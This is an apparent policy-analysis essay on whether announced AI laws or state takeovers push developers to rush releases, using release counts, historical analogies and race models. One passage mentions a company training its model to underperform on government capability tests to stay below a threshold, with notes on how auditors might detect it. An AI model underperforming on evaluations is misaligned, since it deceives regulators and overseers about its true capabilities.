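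New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The previous version would have taken effect 90 days after enactment. The final version also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and replaced a company-size test based on computing power with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

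New York requires the same kind of report as California when a developer releases a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Because this rule covers operating a model, releasing one before the rule takes effect doesn't exempt the developer.

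| Rule | Duties begin | What an earlier release gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| EU, marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 to comply |
| EU, high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change |
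| California, transparency report | 1 January 2026 | No report until a substantial modification |
| New York, transparency report | 1 January 2027 | No report until a substantial modification |
| New York, disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | Nothing |

New York's RAISE Act is weeks away from taking effect. The state's Attorney General announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, and the state has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Several releases in December 2026 would be poor evidence that developers were rushing to beat the law, because they already have to produce a similar report in California.

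### Counting the releases

If developers rushed, more models should have come out just before each start date than just after it, compared with the same weeks a year earlier. The table below is this report's own informal count. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the eight weeks before and the eight weeks after each of the two dates. A release counts if the company gave its best general-purpose model a new name or version number and let customers use it, even as a preview. The count leaves out cheaper versions, coding models, image models and models that anyone can download.

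| Period | Eight weeks before | Eight weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2 August 2025 (EU) | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| Same weeks in 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Grok-2, o1-preview |
| Around 1 January 2026 (California) | GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Same weeks a year earlier | o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

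Around the EU date, the four companies released one model before it and two after, the same as in 2024. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If either company had valued the 2027 deadline highly, it could probably have launched a few days sooner. Anthropic may not have needed to, since Opus 4.1 was an upgrade of a model from May and might count as the same model under the Commission's guidelines.

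The California numbers look more like a rush, but the pattern could be due to chance. Five models came out before the date and three after it, compared with two before and three after a year earlier. If each of the eight releases around January 2026 had been equally likely to fall on either side of the date, five or more would have come before it 36 percent of the time.

Competition explains the cluster at least as well as the laws' start dates do. Four of the five models came out within two weeks in November, one from each company. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, shortly after the press reported that Sam Altman had declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3. The developers also published a system card or similar document with each of the five models, so releasing before the laws took effect saved them little of the work the laws would require.

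The count depends on which releases are included. A looser rule would add o3-pro, a version of OpenAI's o3 that thinks for longer, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, raising the number of releases before the EU date from one to three. Google released Deep Think on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, but it was a version of Gemini 2.5, which was already on the market and so probably had the later deadline anyway. The choice of eight weeks also affects the count, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two days after the last window for early 2025 closed.

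Release dates also can't show what a developer did to meet them. SB 53 was signed only 94 days before it took effect, so a developer rushing to release a model in that time would mostly have had to cut testing. To detect that, researchers would need to know when training ended and how long testing took. For the EU law, they could also check whether developers launched models in Europe unusually early compared with other markets. The training-data summaries would help a little, since AI Accountability Lab notes that those from Anthropic and the French developer Mistral show differences in when each model reached the market.

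### A launch on the day of the ban bill

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. The shared date alone is not evidence that OpenAI rushed to release its model before a ban, or that the sponsors timed their announcement to follow the launch.

OpenAI must have trained the model and prepared the launch well before that day. It might have heard about the bill in advance, but the bill was unlikely to pass, so moving a major launch by a few days would have gained it nothing.

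Such coincidences are also common. The count above has eight major releases in the sixteen weeks around 1 January 2026, or one every fourteen days on average. If releases at that pace fell on random days, any given day would have about a 7 percent chance of at least one release, and about a 66 percent chance of at least one within a week on either side. Legislators announce many AI bills, so some announcements will fall on the same day as a release.

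### What is known about motives

An internal email showing that a company set a launch date to beat a law would be much stronger evidence than any count of releases. None of the legal guides and audits discussed here mentions such an email, or a statement, filing, leak or interview that shows the same thing. This doesn't rule out the motive, since companies seldom explain their release dates in detail, and one that had hurried to avoid a law would have good reason not to admit it.

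Companies publicly responded to the EU rules by trying to soften them or keep some distance from them. Before August 2025, industry lobbyists asked for a grace period and a compute threshold higher than 10^25. Meta declined to sign the code of practice, PPC Land reports. Developers evidently cared about the duties, but these responses are not evidence that anyone tried to release models before the rules applied.

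### Keeping a model under the compute threshold

Developers can also avoid these laws by limiting training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model below the threshold, which it takes from work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists, which means training it further for particular tasks
- reusing parts of existing models
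- expanding a trained model into a larger one instead of starting again
- letting the finished model do more computing each time it answers a question

No leading developer is publicly known to have kept a model under 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid a law. One likely reason is that limiting training would hurt a developer far more than complying would. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example reaches 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 29. A developer that stopped after three days to avoid filing safety reports would give up most of what its chips could do. Smaller developers whose models fall near a threshold have more reason to stay below it.

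Avoidance would be hard to detect from outside. If many developers were keeping below the threshold, estimates of training compute should show many models just under it and few just over. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators in Europe and the United States rely on figures that developers report themselves. A company could therefore use more than 10^25 operations and report fewer.

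A drop in training compute can also have causes unrelated to regulation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting better returns from the later stages of training. GPT-5 was probably still well above the EU threshold, so the drop is unlikely to have been an attempt to avoid the law.

The laws already block some of these routes. The European Commission can declare that a model poses a systemic risk even if its training stayed below 10^25 operations. California counts the computing used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning or other major changes, so a developer can't stay below 10^26 by training in stages. Neither threshold counts the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, although that computing can make the model considerably more capable.

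The EU rules may leave another gap when two unrelated companies work on the same model. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total, 1.19 × 10^25, is over the threshold, but neither company crossed it alone, and the second used just under a third of the original compute. The Commission could still designate the model if it found out how capable the model was.

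California will review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify which models and developers the law covers, according to AGORA. If outsiders could verify this, it would be easier to tell whether any developer was staying under the threshold only on paper.

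## Whether an announced trigger would worsen the AI race

AI developers had little to gain by releasing a model before the European or Californian duties began, so their behaviour reveals little about how they would react to a halt or a takeover. The fishers, oil owners, drivers and chip buyers had more at stake, and their behaviour suggests that an announced trigger would worsen the race among AI developers if companies could keep what they gained before it took effect. The damage would probably come more from shorter safety testing than from faster research.

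### When notice caused a rush

| Case | Notice | What early movers kept | Spare capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Islands fishing ban | 6.5 months, perhaps 16 | Their whole catch | Boats could arrive within weeks | Large surge, cause disputed |
| Atlantic fishing ban | 2 months | Their whole catch | Some free boats, little worth catching | No rush |
| California groundwater limits | More than 25 years | Probably no larger allowance | Little without new orchards or wells | No detectable change |
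| US climate bill (oil) | Over a year of debate, never passed | Money from oil already sold | Stored oil and working wells | Slightly earlier sales |
| Threat of oil nationalization | No fixed date | Money taken out, but not wells | Working wells only | Mixed, often less drilling |
| Uber's growth, 2015 to 2018 | Three years in which a cap might return | Every licensed car | Drivers' cars, investors' money | Fast growth, mostly from demand |
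| New York licence freeze, 2018 | 6 days from the vote | The licence | Only a form to file | 7,434 applications in six days |
| New York electric-car licences, 2023 | Less than 5 days | The licence | Only a form to file | Nearly 8,000 applications |
| Truck engine standards, 2007 | About 6 years | A cheaper truck | Replacements due soon, factory slots | Surge, then slump |
| US controls on AI chips | None to 120 days, longer by rumour | The chips | Cash and suppliers' stocks | Stockpiling |
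| EU and California AI laws | 3 months to about a year | Small or temporary exemptions | Testing time | No clear rush |

People rushed both when they had less than five days' notice and when they had about six years', so the length of notice alone explains little about whether people rush. Truck buyers knew the date from 2001 but mostly waited until 2006, so a longer notice period may only postpone a rush. California's farmers have more than thirteen years left before their deadline, and some could still pump more as it approaches.

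People rushed most clearly when they kept what they gained and could act quickly with money, equipment or paperwork they already had. The farmers had neither advantage. The tuna crews off New England had both, but the reserve held little that they wanted. The reward for acting early also has to be large compared with what people would have earned by carrying on as usual.

The licence rushes are the strongest evidence, because applications jumped within days of a council vote and a court order. The surges in fishing and truck sales may also have had other causes. None of the cases shows whether one company's haste leads its rivals to take risks, which is the main worry about AI.

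### Five premises

The argument that an announced trigger would worsen the race has five premises:

1. Developers expect the trigger.
2. They keep the positions they gain before it.
3. They have speed in reserve.
4. Using that speed costs safety.
5. Rivals respond by speeding up too.

Developers have considered a takeover. Futurism reported that Sam Altman said in March 2026 that he had thought about nationalization but that it didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Partial seizures are easier to imagine. When OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, some observers proposed that the government seize part of their stock, according to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

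Companies may act on a law even if they don't think it likely to pass, as the oil sales before the failed climate bill suggest. Cutting a safety test costs very little money, as does selling stored oil early. A trigger that most executives consider unlikely could therefore lead companies to shorten testing long before it led any of them to build.

Whether companies keep their early gains depends mostly on the text of the law, and the Sanders bills differ on this. People who depend on a company can also protect its gains, as drivers did for Uber in New York but not in Hungary or Denmark. A hospital that relies on a model could similarly protect its developer.

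Experts think racing is dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks in late 2025. Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems came joint first for expected severity. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organizations and governments added no further safeguards. With practical safeguards, their average estimate was 10 percent or lower. But these are opinions about the future and don't measure how much testing a developer skips when it hurries.

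Some ways of hurrying may not reduce safety. Signing a long lease or paying out cash doesn't make a company's models more dangerous. A developer that tried to become indispensable by serving more people with the chips it already had would slow its own research, because it would have less computing left for it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, would slow research deliberately in this way by requiring developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers.

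The cluster of releases in late 2025 suggests that rivals watch each other. Their leaders also describe restraint as something they would do together. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the pace of AI shouldn't be left to any one lab.

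The companies haven't yet agreed to slow down. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of the race.

It is less clear that rivals would match one company's change of speed. In Gan's main scenario, with three equal labs, a small change in one lab's speed does not affect the others'. If one lab almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule that held all three to the same low level would cut it to 6 percent. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, also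 found that the pattern of competition matters. They simulated races in which a few developers competed with many others while most competed with only a few, and unsafe behaviour spread less than when everyone was equally connected.

The argument can hold even if developers rarely imitate each other, however, because a trigger written into law affects them all on the same day. Each could decide to rush for its own reasons, without waiting to see what the others did.

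### Developers already at full speed

The most serious objection to the argument that an announced trigger would worsen the AI race is that developers already going as fast as they can have nothing to bring forward. This objection is largely right about research. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on gradual government control of AI companies, puts private funding of the frontier AI industry above $1 trillion, so money has hardly been scarce. The leading developers already release major models in quick succession. A developer that wants more chips also depends on its suppliers, so it may not be able to get them sooner.

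A developer can still move the chips it has from one use to another. In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent to serve customers. The lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it dropped all its customers and put 95 percent of its computing power into research, it would take 14.6 months.

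That saves only 3.4 months, because in the model a lab needs four times the research computing to double its pace. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of any company, but they illustrate how little the lab would gain in return for losing its income and the users who make it hard to shut down.

A developer could also release a model weeks sooner by shortening its final checks, without buying more chips or losing customers. This would not make the model more capable, but if a law exempts models already on sale, the release date determines whether the model is covered.

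Companies also have room to expand their contracts without extra computing. They could sign up a ministry for ten years instead of three, or promise to buy more from a supplier.

A developer could also prepare for the end of a halt. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. It warns that companies might generate and stockpile training data beforehand. Some of the work the pause was meant to delay would then already be done when training resumed.

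The objection is therefore a reason to expect only a limited speed-up in research, but companies could still rush to release their models. A trigger based on the date models went on sale would put the most pressure on the work that keeps them safe.

### How the size of the prize affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this pressure. Each of n teams has a skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

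A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which they call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each team chooses

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning, which is worth more when e is large. It also makes the team's own AI riskier, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens in one case out of n.

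When there are two teams and μ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5 in the two-team race, both teams choose full safety.

A trigger that froze the companies' positions would make coming second worse, so it would raise e and reduce safety. Taking the same fraction from every company would change nothing in this model, because the values of winning and losing would fall in the same proportion and a disaster would still be worth zero.

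The model also implies that laws making companies report their capabilities could make disaster more likely. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know each other's skill, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model two companies that can watch each other and stop at any time. If each immediately sees when the other stops, development ends at a definite point. If each finds out only after a very long delay, both may carry on until disaster, because a company that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time to stop too.

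The two results differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once. AI companies choose repeatedly, so the second model seems closer to their situation, but they can hide a new AI system from rivals for months. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before rivals find out and find that a longer delay makes breaking away more attractive, because the company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

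### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask how the length of a race changes the need for regulation. In their model, developers work through W rounds of development, earn income b in each round and compete for a prize B at the end. A careless developer moves s times as fast as a careful one but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

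In the main example, the prize for winning the race (B) is 10,000 and the ordinary income (b) is 4 per round. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the ordinary income, so speed matters most. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and careful developers usually do better.

For short races, two formulas determine whether regulation helps. Developers as a group gain more from being careful when

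p > 1 − 1/s,

but careful behaviour spreads on its own only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 appears because a careless developer's winnings, added up over both kinds of rival, are three times a careful developer's. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one, for a total of 1.5 prizes. A careful developer wins half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, for a total of 0.5.

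If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are setback risks of about 33 and 78 percent. Between them, regulation helps because everyone would gain from being careful but nobody chooses to be. Above 78 percent, fear of a setback is enough to make developers careful. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues find that restrictions reduce the developers' combined gains. In long races with little risk, they even recommend encouraging developers to take more risk.

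Those recommendations are based only on what developers gain and lose. Han and colleagues got similar results when they spread the setback among all the developers, but they left out harm to the public. If a failure could kill people outside the industry, regulation could be worthwhile at a much lower probability of failure.

An announced trigger can make a race shorter. Suppose the developers in this example expected a race of 10,000 rounds, which makes the prize worth 1 per round, less than their ordinary income. If a law froze everyone's market position after 100 rounds, and the leading position was worth nearly as much as the original prize, they would be competing for almost 100 per round. Han and colleagues don't study such a law, but their results imply that it could create the kind of race that careless developers win.

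In a later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han and colleagues model a race in which careful developers can slow down careless rivals or help other careful ones, but lose some of their own speed by doing so. Punishing carelessness can make developers safer, but it can also hold back useful work. Rewarding care avoids that problem. A trigger based on revenue or training compute neither punishes carelessness nor rewards care, because it penalizes large developers however careful they are.

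Weak safety requirements can also make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that develops a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it. In this model, a low legal minimum can lead the developer to do only what the law requires, even if it would have made the system safer without the law.

### Adding a takeover to the 2026 models

Neither these models nor the other recent ones discussed here include a state that might take over companies. Two of the 2026 models still give some idea of what would happen if there were one.

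In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, called its hurdle. The danger here is the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over time. For labs that race, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly interest rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, an interest rate of 0.25 percent, a κ of 7.5 percent and a prize worth half the total, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent, because the industry as a whole gains nothing when one lab wins instead of another.

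If the state might take over any lab that hasn't finished, while a lab that has finished keeps everything, the risk works like a higher interest rate, as it does with oil. A takeover risk of about 2.7 percent a year would raise the hurdle rate to 8.9 percent. At that rate, according to Gan's figures, the labs put 75 percent of their computing into research instead of 50 percent. They finish in about 16 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 79 percent.

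Gan doesn't make this calculation, and the starting figure of 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from evidence. The result still suggests that even a modest threat could change how labs use their chips, although labs already racing would finish only slightly sooner.

If the state instead took the same fraction of every lab's value no matter when the lab finished, the hurdle would stay at 8.3 percent. Taking two-thirds of the prize alone, and leaving the rest of each lab's value untouched, would have a large effect, cutting research to about 8 percent of computing and the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. In this model, a levy slows the race only if it falls more heavily on the prize than on the rest of a lab's value.

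The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also suggests that companies would be more likely to race if a takeover could come at any time, because a constant risk of losing everything would make them care less about the distant future. But the model assumes that development costs nothing, so it leaves out the main reason insecure oil owners often drilled less.

A trigger that made winning less valuable may not stop firms from racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once there are enough firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly human-level AI, has a negative expected value for them. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

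### Two companies and a deadline

A small example shows how the terms of a trigger can start a rush or prevent one. Two companies compete for a market worth 10. Each can hold back or rush, and rushing costs 1.2. If both do the same thing, they split the market equally.

Without a trigger, each company gets 5 if both hold back. If one rushes alone, it gets 6 and its rival gets 4, but rushing uses up 1.2, which leaves the company that rushed with 4.8. If its rival rushes, a company gets 4 by holding back and 3.8 by rushing too. Both companies therefore hold back.

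If a law is set to freeze the two companies' positions on a certain date, the slower one can never catch up after that. A company that rushes alone then gets 7 and its rival gets 3.

| Law | Both hold back | Lone rusher | Its rival | Both rush | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 5 each | 4.8 | 4 | 3.8 each | Hold back |
| Trigger freezes positions | 5 each | 5.8 | 3 | 3.8 each | Rush |
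| Trigger freezes positions and takes half | 2.5 each | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 each | Hold back |

With the freeze, rushing is better whatever the other company does, since 5.8 is more than 5 and 3.8 is more than 3. So both rush, and each ends up with 3.8 instead of 5. Neither gets ahead of the other, and the only lasting result is that both gave up money and care.

If the state also takes half of both companies, each does better by not rushing. A company that rushes gets 2.3 instead of 2.5 if its rival holds back, and 1.3 instead of 1.5 if its rival rushes too. The state takes half of the market share the company gains by rushing, but the company still bears the full cost. With these numbers, any state share above 40 percent would stop the rush. With a 5 percent stake, like the one Altman reportedly floated, both companies would still rush.

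If the law would only freeze positions, the companies start rushing only when they also think it is more than 20 percent likely. They hold back however likely it is if it would take half as well.

This result seems to conflict with the race models, in which taking an equal fraction from everyone changes nothing. The results differ because companies in the example spend money to go faster, and the state doesn't refund it. In the models, companies go faster by accepting a greater chance of losing everything, and they have less to lose when their own stake is smaller.

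Suppose rushing cost no money but added a 20 percent chance of a disaster that left the company with nothing. With positions frozen, a company that rushed alone could expect 5.6 instead of 5. If the state took half, the company could expect 2.8 instead of 2.5, so it would still rush. A large public stake might therefore discourage companies from spending heavily on overtime and express deliveries but leave them just as willing to skip tests.

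### When the trigger falls on whoever arrives first

A capability trigger could slow the race if it penalized only the first company to reach a certain ability. In the two-company example, suppose positions stay open and the state takes half of whichever company arrives first. Each company would then do better by holding back, whatever its rival did. If the rival held back, a company that rushed would keep 3 of its 6 and have 1.8 left after costs, compared with 5 if it also held back. If the rival rushed, a company would have 1.3 if it rushed too and they arrived together, compared with 4 if it held back.

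A company in that position would want to be just below the threshold, or appear to be. It might train its AI to do badly on the government's tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by using AI to search the company's research records. A company could also avoid running the tests at all, which the superintelligence bill might encourage.

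The penalty might even become a reward. A government that took over the leading developer could give it public money, chips and protection from competitors. If that support raised the company's value from 6 to more than 12.4, its owners would gain more by rushing and keeping half than by holding back. Aramco's owners had some reason to think this way, since they could hope to keep selling Saudi oil after losing the fields.

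The trigger's terms for the other companies also matter. If the first company to reach the threshold caused a halt for the whole industry, it would have the most capable model when the halt began. Companies would therefore race to reach the threshold first, as in the earlier example of the frozen market.

State control of one developer could also make the others race less. The Harris School of Public Policy's summary (2026) of work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reports that a public AI project that put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. A developer under state control could have the same effect, but only if the government wanted caution. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A company that expected to become part of such a program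 would have a strong reason to be ahead when the government chose a partner.

### Rivals abroad

An American trigger wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but this wouldn't necessarily make American companies hurry more, as many people expect. Suppose one of the two companies in the example is American and the other foreign, and a law halts only the American one. The foreign company then takes 2 from the American company's share of the market.

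If neither company rushed, the American one would end up with 3 instead of 5. If it rushed alone, it would end up with 4 instead of 6, or 2.8 after the cost of rushing. It would still hold back, because it loses the same 2 either way. It would be better off rushing only if a model finished before the halt helped it defend itself. If such a model cut the loss from 2 to 1, the company would end up with 3.8 after the cost of rushing, so it would rush.

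An American company could plausibly hope for that, because a newly finished model might stay competitive for a while. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. They do this partly through distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers.

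That dependence also makes a rush less useful. If American companies released stronger models just before a halt, Chinese developers would have better ones to learn from. The AI Futures Project also says that American companies are far from being able to protect their models against theft by a foreign state. A company that spent its last months before a trigger on speed instead of security might lose much of its new lead through theft.

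Foreign competition could also make a domestic halt less likely or shorter. The US AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win the race. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that a race to AGI is already under way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a country can sometimes serve its own interests by stopping work on superintelligence, depending on factors such as the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty of the outcome. If the US and its rival both reached that conclusion, American developers would have less reason to worry about foreign competitors after stopping.

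The AI Futures Project expects that a US-only slowdown could last a year or so at most, and would let American companies speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Companies that expected such a short slowdown would have less reason to release an unfinished model before it began, and more reason to stockpile chips and training data so they could move quickly when it ended.

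## How to write a trigger that does not reward haste

Legislators can decide what a company keeps if it builds before a law applies, though they can't control how fast rival AI developers want to go. Under the decision rule, haste is more profitable when g, the share of a position's value that an early builder keeps, is well above s, the share a late builder keeps, and when c, the extra cost of hurrying, is low. Seven remedies can make haste less profitable, either by bringing g closer to s or by raising c. Some of the best models are British nationalization laws, whose drafters expected owners to act before the laws applied.

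### Setting the cut-off date in the past

If the cut-off date is earlier than the law's passage, a company that starts building after reading the bill no longer gets the higher share, g. The US Congress used such a date in the *Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (1999). Until then, almost any company, including one outside finance, could own a single thrift (a savings bank that mainly makes home loans). A draft of *Title IV—Unitary Savings and Loan Holding Companies* barred non-financial companies from taking control of a thrift after 4 May 1999. The act became law on 12 November, so a retailer that bought a thrift that summer gained no lasting right to keep it.

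Companies that already owned a thrift, or had applied to buy one by 4 May, kept their rights. FindLaw's *The Grandfathered Thrift Holding Company* describes those rights as offering more diverse opportunities than anything else in US banking. If the cut-off had been in November, other companies would have had good reason to hurry to buy a thrift or apply for one.

A past date can also determine which companies a law covers. In 1948, Britain's Labour government introduced a bill to nationalize steel. According to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1948), one test was whether a company had averaged more than 20,000 tons of steel ingots a year in 1946 and 1947. A steelmaker couldn't escape by cutting its output in 1948. An AI law could similarly use revenue from a year that has already ended, though it would need a second test for companies that grew later.

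The cut-off date has to come before companies expect the law. In the Phoenix Islands, boats seem to have increased their fishing months before the president's speech, so a cut-off on the day he spoke would have missed part of the rush. If legislators always set the cut-off at the day a bill is introduced, companies would learn to act before then.

A cut-off date in the past can seem unfair, because a company that bought a thrift in June 1999 broke no law at the time. The objection is weaker if a published bill had already named the date. American courts tolerate some backdating outside criminal law. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax change that reached back about fourteen months, but stressed that the period was modest. Kaplow points out that even laws that aren't backdated affect past decisions. If a tax rule changes one year into a thirty-year investment,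 the new rule applies to the remaining twenty-nine years of returns.

### Taking effect at once

A trigger that takes effect immediately raises c, because firms can't finish a data centre in a day, even with overtime. Britain's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* passed every stage in Parliament on 12 April 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act* (2025), and its powers took effect the same day. It lets a minister direct how a steel company uses its assets if production has stopped or may stop. The prime minister had explained the reasons for recalling Parliament only the day before, LexBlog reports.

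Even a day is long enough for a company to do something it has already prepared, such as releasing a finished AI model. And a bill as ambitious as the Sanders proposals would normally spend months in Congress, so companies would have warning even if it took effect the day it passed.

Quick drafting reduces the time for consultation and can leave important questions open, as when the 2025 act left any compensation to later regulations. Companies also need time to comply with complicated duties, but legislators can give them that time without giving them time to build. For example, a law could cover every model released from the day of its announcement and still give developers six months to file the documents. Giving less notice can work too, as when the US government cut the notice for Nvidia's chips from a month to six days in October 2023.

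### Letting exemptions expire

If a law has no exemptions, g equals s, at least on paper. A temporary exemption narrows the gap without closing it. Suppose a data centre will earn $10 billion evenly over ten years, and the law takes half the earnings of any site it covers. With a permanent exemption, an early builder keeps everything, so g is 1 and s is 0.5. If the exemption lasts two years, the early builder gets two years of full earnings and eight years of half, so g is 0.6. With a one-in-five chance of the law, the gain from rushing falls from $1 billion to $0.2 billion, which no longer covers an extra cost of $0.6 billion. (These figures are invented and ignore interest.)

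The EU set an expiry date of this kind when it gave AI models already on the market two more years to comply. Two years is a small part of a data centre's life but can be the whole commercial life of a model. For a model that sells for one year, the proportional equivalent of a two-year exemption for a data centre would be about ten weeks.

Ending an exemption is difficult because people may depend on what it protects. Shavell's argument for grandfathering implies that closing a useful data centre could do more harm than good. The government could instead charge the owner for the exemption. Kaplow stresses that legal changes create winners as well as losers, and that governments should usually treat gains and losses similarly. A building freeze gives the owner of a finished data centre a windfall, and taxing that windfall would reduce the reward for finishing early while letting the site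 keep running.

### Phasing the rule in

Phasing in a rule replaces one large gap between g and s with several small ones. Suppose the owners of a $10 billion data centre keep all of it if they finish this year, 95 percent if they finish next year, and five points less for each year after that, until their share reaches 50 percent. Even if the law is certain, finishing a year sooner is worth only $0.5 billion, less than the $0.6 billion it costs to hurry. If the whole drop came on one day, finishing just before it would be worth $5 billion more than finishing just after.

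The US truck standards are a partial precedent. Engine makers could phase in the limit on nitrogen oxides between 2007 and 2010 and earn credits for selling cleaner engines early. Researchers found no clear rush before the 2010 standard, but weak demand for trucks after the recession could also explain this.

A phased rule gives less protection until it is complete. That may be acceptable for a tax, but a government can't usefully ban 5 percent of a dangerous training run. It could instead add duties in steps, for example by requiring a report at 10^24 operations, outside testing at 10^25 and official approval at 10^26. Crossing any one of those lines would burden a developer less than crossing a single line that triggered all the duties.

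### Limiting growth near the threshold

A standstill duty bars companies just below a threshold from growing past it without permission. It raises c because a company that hurries also risks a penalty. The 1948 steel bill had a similar rule. Companies making less than 5,000 tons needed no licence. Those between 5,000 tons and the takeover threshold were entitled to one, but could grow only to twice their 1946–47 output or to the threshold, whichever was lower. A company that had made 8,000 tons of ingots could grow to 16,000, while one that had made 15,000 could grow only to the threshold of 20,000. Any further growth needed the minister's permission.

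The minister, George Strauss, wanted this limit to protect the planning of the nationalized industry, and it wouldn't have applied until the bill became law. It is therefore not evidence that a standstill can prevent a rush. But because the limit was based on past output, a company couldn't earn a larger allowance by producing more in 1948, and small companies still had room to grow.

An AI version could let each developer double the training compute of its largest past run, up to the threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer that has used 3 × 10^24 operations could go to 6 × 10^24, and one that has used 8 × 10^24 could go only to 10^25. Developers would have to report large runs before starting them, because otherwise officials might discover a violation only after the model was finished. Better training methods could still make models more capable within the limit.

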